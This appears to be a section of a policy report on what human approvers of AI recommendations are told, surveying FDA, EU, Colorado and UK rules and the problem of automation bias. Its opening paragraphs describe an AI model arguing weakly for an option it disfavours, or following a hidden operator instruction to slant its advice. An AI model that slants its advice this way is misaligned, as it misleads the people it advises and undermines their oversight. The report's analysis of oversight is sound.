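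However, the same assistant might write a weak case for A, especially if the operator has told it to favour B. Even without such an instruction, it may argue more persuasively for the option it believes is better. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports this pattern, though the judge in that study was an AI model. It would be safer to get the case for A from a different model that has not seen the operator's instructions. Both cases could still leave out a third option, such as buying from A and keeping more stock.

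When the facts are settled, presenting a second side can do harm by making a wrong answer seem as credible as the right one. In tests by Carro and colleagues with AI judges, the small model Gemma-3-4B answered 72.3% of questions correctly before reading debates and 47.5% afterwards, although GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. A user deciding whether to send report.csv can check the log to see whether the file contains raw invoice rows. For errors of this kind, the record or the relevant line of the source is more useful than a debate.

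When the evidence favours one option, the display should show by how much. The factory's assistant could present the case for A next to the $50,000 difference in expected cost, so the manager can see the choice is close. If B were cheaper and more reliable, a full page in favour of A would only waste the manager's time or lead them to reject a sound decision.

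## What does the law require approvers to be told?

Few rules cover what approvers must see or understand, so organisations mostly choose what to show them. Laws on AI decisions usually concern the people affected, such as patients, job applicants and borrowers. The table gives the status of the main rules for approvers in December 2026.

| Rule | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, section 520(o)(1)(E) | Software that advises health professionals | In force, with new non-binding guidance from January 2026 |
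| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | High-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants | Law since 2024, but most companies have until December 2027 to comply |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Decisions about people's jobs, housing, loans, healthcare and similar matters | Starts on 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant automated decisions about individuals | In force since February 2026 |

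### Medical software in the United States

The closest legal counterpart to the intelligence standards is a condition for avoiding regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016, Congress exempted software that meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces.
2. It works with medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines.
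3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is meant to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

Developers therefore have a commercial reason to explain their software's advice. Software that fails the fourth criterion can still be sold, but as a device under FDA oversight. In effect, Congress let an informed clinician's review replace a regulator's. This relies heavily on disclosure, even though people in experiments often accepted wrong advice that came with an explanation.

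The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out what the agency thinks a clinician needs. Developers may use another approach if it meets the legal test. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- the product's purpose, and the users and patients it is for;
- the information it needs about a patient, with instructions on how to obtain it, why it matters and how good the data must be;
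- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm, including their general method, their data and the results of clinical studies;
- relevant facts about the individual patient, and anything unknown, such as missing or corrupted data.

Developers should describe the underlying sources even if the software is proprietary. They should also begin with the information that matters most to the decision and make further detail available, similar to the layers CETaS proposed.

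Two of the FDA's examples show how much detail it expects. Both are programs that search a database of clinical studies and rank treatments for a patient, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program gives the doctor the full study reports and the drugs' warnings, and explains how it selected the studies. It summarises the strength of each study, including the number of patients and whether the study was randomised, and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The depression program discloses what it took from the patient's record, but does not provide the full reports, identify the best-matching studies or give the warnings. The FDA would exempt the cancer program and regulate the depression program as a device.

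A doctor using the cancer program could discover that a drug ranked first because of one small study of much younger patients. With the depression program, the doctor would see only the ranking and the patient information used to produce it.

In a third example, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics, but the doctor can't tell which parts of the patient's record it used, which variables most influenced its advice, or whether the developers tested it on cases they hadn't used to build it. The FDA would regulate this software too.

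The guidance covers sources and missing information well. It is weaker than Directive 203 on confidence, because study results show how well the software performs in general, not how well founded its advice is for one patient. It does not call for disclosure of key assumptions or of what would reverse the recommendation. It favours alternatives, since the third criterion requires a list of options rather than a single directive. The FDA makes an exception when only one option is clinically appropriate, and the software need not explain why it left an option out.

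The FDA also recognises that disclosure doesn't help someone who has no time to read it. It considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to fail the fourth criterion, and notes that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. According to National Law Review, the January 2026 revision removed most of the language under which software for urgent decisions automatically failed the third criterion, but added urgency and the level of automation to the discussion of the fourth.

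AI software that looks for bleeding on a head scan analyses a medical image, so it is a device no matter how much it discloses. What the doctor sees depends on the FDA's other rules.

The list also omits commercial interests, which have already influenced the advice medical software gives doctors. In January 2020, the US Department of Justice announced that Practice Fusion, which made software for patient records, would pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations. The company admitted taking money from an opioid manufacturer in return for designing alerts that would encourage doctors to prescribe more opioids. Prosecutors treated the payment as an illegal kickback. Even the full reports of every relevant study would not have told a doctor about the payment.

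### The European Union

The EU AI Act divides the task of informing approvers between the provider, which develops a high-risk system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 13, the provider must make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and limitations, and the measures for human oversight.

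Article 14 is about the person who oversees the system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, that person must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or stop the system.

Under Article 26, the deployer must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

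Most of this information describes the system, not the individual recommendation. A recruiter could know a ranking tool's overall accuracy and every documented limitation without learning why it put one applicant above another. Article 13 calls for information that helps explain outputs, but only "where applicable", and it does not specify sources, assumptions or rejected alternatives for each output.

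The reference to automation bias is welcome, but knowing about the bias does little to prevent it. Physicians with 20 hours of AI training still followed errors deliberately placed in the AI's advice, and a general warning did not protect people who wrote with a biased AI. Article 14 is stricter about identifying people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

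These obligations were originally due to apply from August 2026. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, says most global companies must comply by December 2027, and complains that nobody has explained exactly how to do so or who the human should be.

People affected by a decision have separate rights under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and Article 15 gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. A company therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by having someone at the lender sign the refusal.

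In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court held that an affected person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. It suggested that the company might do this by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. That is a reversal condition, but the company owes it to the applicant, not the approver. A rejected borrower could therefore get a better explanation than the loan officer had when signing.

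### Colorado

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) has the most specific definition of human review among these rules. The reviewer must be trained to review the decision and have authority to approve, change or override it. They must consider available, relevant primary evidence and not default to the system's output. They also need enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of input, and the principal factors that generated it. The law does not require disclosure of trade secrets such as source code.

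This standard applies only to the review that a person can request after an unfavourable decision, and only to the extent that review is "commercially reasonable". A recruiter who initially rejects an applicant does not have to meet it.

The requirement to understand the "principal factors" also assumes that someone knows them. The developer of a simple scoring formula can list the variables and their weights. But when a language model writes a paragraph about each applicant, the paragraph may leave out what influenced the result, so an employer could pass it to the reviewer in good faith without disclosing the real factors. Rerunning the model with changed inputs would give better evidence of what those factors were, but the law does not mention this.

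For the first decision, Colorado relies on a presumption. The law covers an AI output only if it "materially influences" a decision, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Employers might say that the AI only advised and a person decided. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, describes how the rules adopted by the state's attorney general in November 2026 deal with this:

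1. The AI produces a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output about a person.
2. Someone at the organisation reviews that output before or during the decision.
3. The output is then presumed to have materially influenced the decision.
4. The organisation can rebut the presumption with evidence of how the person decided.

Evidence that helps rebut the presumption includes an independent review of substantial information other than the AI's output, enough time, authority and expertise to carry out that review, and a decision that went against the AI. In an example from the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who just hires the top name on a ranked list can't rebut the presumption.

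The August draft's presumption was narrower, applying only if the output was also consistent with the final outcome, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*. The draft list of evidence in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) included a judgment recorded before the reviewer saw the output. Unlike evidence of time and expertise alone, such a record would show what the AI changed.

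The presumption is sensible, because the organisation is much better placed than a rejected applicant to know how it decided. But the evidence that rebuts it mainly shows that a person could have decided independently. AI advice strongly influenced even the expert pathologists who had made their own estimates first, so an employer with equally qualified staff could rebut the presumption even if the AI's score had decided who got the job.

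A decision that went against the AI is also ambiguous evidence, because the approver may have rejected good advice.

If the organisation rebuts the presumption, the law does not cover its use of the tool, so it would not owe the applicant a notice, an explanation or a review. Rebutting the presumption does not settle whether the decision was discriminatory. Staney reports that if the law does apply, a rejected candidate must receive a disclosure within 30 days. A candidate who asks for human review must get a confirmation within 10 days and a completed review within 45 days, and AI may not assist with that review.

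Staney notes that the rules were adopted but not yet final at the start of December. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and organisations have 60 days to correct a violation. A court has paused enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

California's rules start on the same day but apply to fewer systems. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they cover a system only if it makes a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A business that meets this test avoids the rules and does not face Colorado's presumption that the output mattered.

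### The United Kingdom

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. Under the new Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When judging whether involvement was meaningful, an organisation must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

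Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Article 22C gives affected people safeguards, including information about the decision and a chance to contest it. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement. None of Articles 22A to 22D lists what the human must see. Involvement hardly seems meaningful if the person had no basis for disagreeing, but that is an inference from the word "meaningful", and it gives approvers no list of disclosures they can enforce.

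Public bodies have an older duty that may require more. In *Secretary of State for Education v Tameside* (1976), a minister had ordered a newly elected council to carry out its predecessor's plan for reorganising schools. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled against the minister. Lord Diplock held that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

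Suppose a benefits officer stops someone's payments on an AI's recommendation without asking which records the AI used. The claimant could argue that the decision was unlawful, even though a person signed it, because the officer did not take reasonable steps to find out. This duty to inquire falls on the official who decides, so it could require disclosure that data protection law does not mention.

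However, the duty does not apply to private companies such as the factory. Courts also largely let officials decide how much to inquire, and generally intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The claimant would have to learn about the AI's role and then go to court, by which time the payments would already have stopped.

A 2020 case on facial recognition, *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police*, supports the argument. Officers checked the software's matches before acting on them, but the Court of Appeal still found that the force had breached its equality duty because it had never tried to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer would not disclose details of its training data, and the court held that commercial confidentiality did not excuse the force. The case concerned the Equality Act and not *Tameside*, but it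 is a precedent for holding that an official's check on each output does not replace a proper inquiry into the tool.

### Which disclosures does no rule require?

The table compares the three sets of rules that describe what an approver should know. It leaves out the UK because Articles 22A to 22D don't list what an approver should know.

| Element | FDA guidance | EU AI Act | Colorado's review after a decision |
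|---|---|---|---|
| Sources and their quality | Yes | Data for the system, not sources for each output | Primary evidence and categories of input |
| Confidence | Study results and missing patient data | Accuracy of the system | Material limitations |
| Key assumptions | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Alternatives | A list of options, without reasons for rejecting others | Not listed | Not listed |
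| Operator's instructions to the AI | Not listed | Not listed | Only if they count as a principal factor |
| Operator's interests | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

The omissions matter most when the AI leans toward one option. In Anthropic's trial, participants needed to be told the case for the other option or the hidden instruction, and no rule in the table clearly requires disclosing either. Colorado's rule comes closest, because an instruction to favour one type of candidate could well count as a principal factor in a recommendation. But an operator might call the instruction a trade secret, and the reviewer would normally see the explanation only after the applicant had been rejected and had complained.

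Many approvals fall outside these rules. The factory manager choosing a supplier and the user sending report.csv, a business file, are not treating a patient, using a high-risk system or making a significant decision about an individual. Their software will show them useful information only if a company chooses to show it or a contract requires it.

### Do detailed rules only produce paperwork?

Business groups object to the cost and timing of rules like Colorado's. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) of the US Chamber of Commerce called some of the requirements infeasible and complained that the state had not estimated what compliance would cost. Crenshaw asked for at least 12 months after the final rules are published. AFSA (2026), a trade association for American lenders, warned that its members might have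 two months or less to find qualified reviewers, train them, give them access to primary evidence and document their work.

These complaints about the timetable are reasonable, and a cost estimate would help. But a longer timetable would not stop reviewers from filling in forms without thinking. A recruiter's tick beside "I considered other evidence" would probably be no more accurate than what participants in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment said about their use of sources.

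Without records of the review, nobody can audit an approval, because a recruiter who spent half an hour on an application leaves the same signature as one who clicked "reject" after five seconds. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the Colorado rules by the graduate student Kerry Thornhill, proposes keeping records of what reviewers considered. Colorado's law requires organisations to keep compliance records for three years. It gives version numbers and change logs as examples, but doesn't mention what appeared on the reviewer's screen.

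Records are easier to justify when software makes them during the review. It can save the recommendation as the approver saw it, which documents they opened, how long they took and any view they entered beforehand. Such a record takes less staff time than a written justification and is harder to invent afterwards. It would also let an auditor see whether a recruiter had opened the work samples before rejecting someone.

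Even a complete log can't show how many bad recommendations approvers accept. Finding that out requires testing the approvers, as Green proposes, and none of these rules explicitly requires such a test. The FDA comes closest, commenting that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. Without such tests, Green's criticism applies to detailed rules as well as vague ones, because many signed reviews could make a faulty system look safe.
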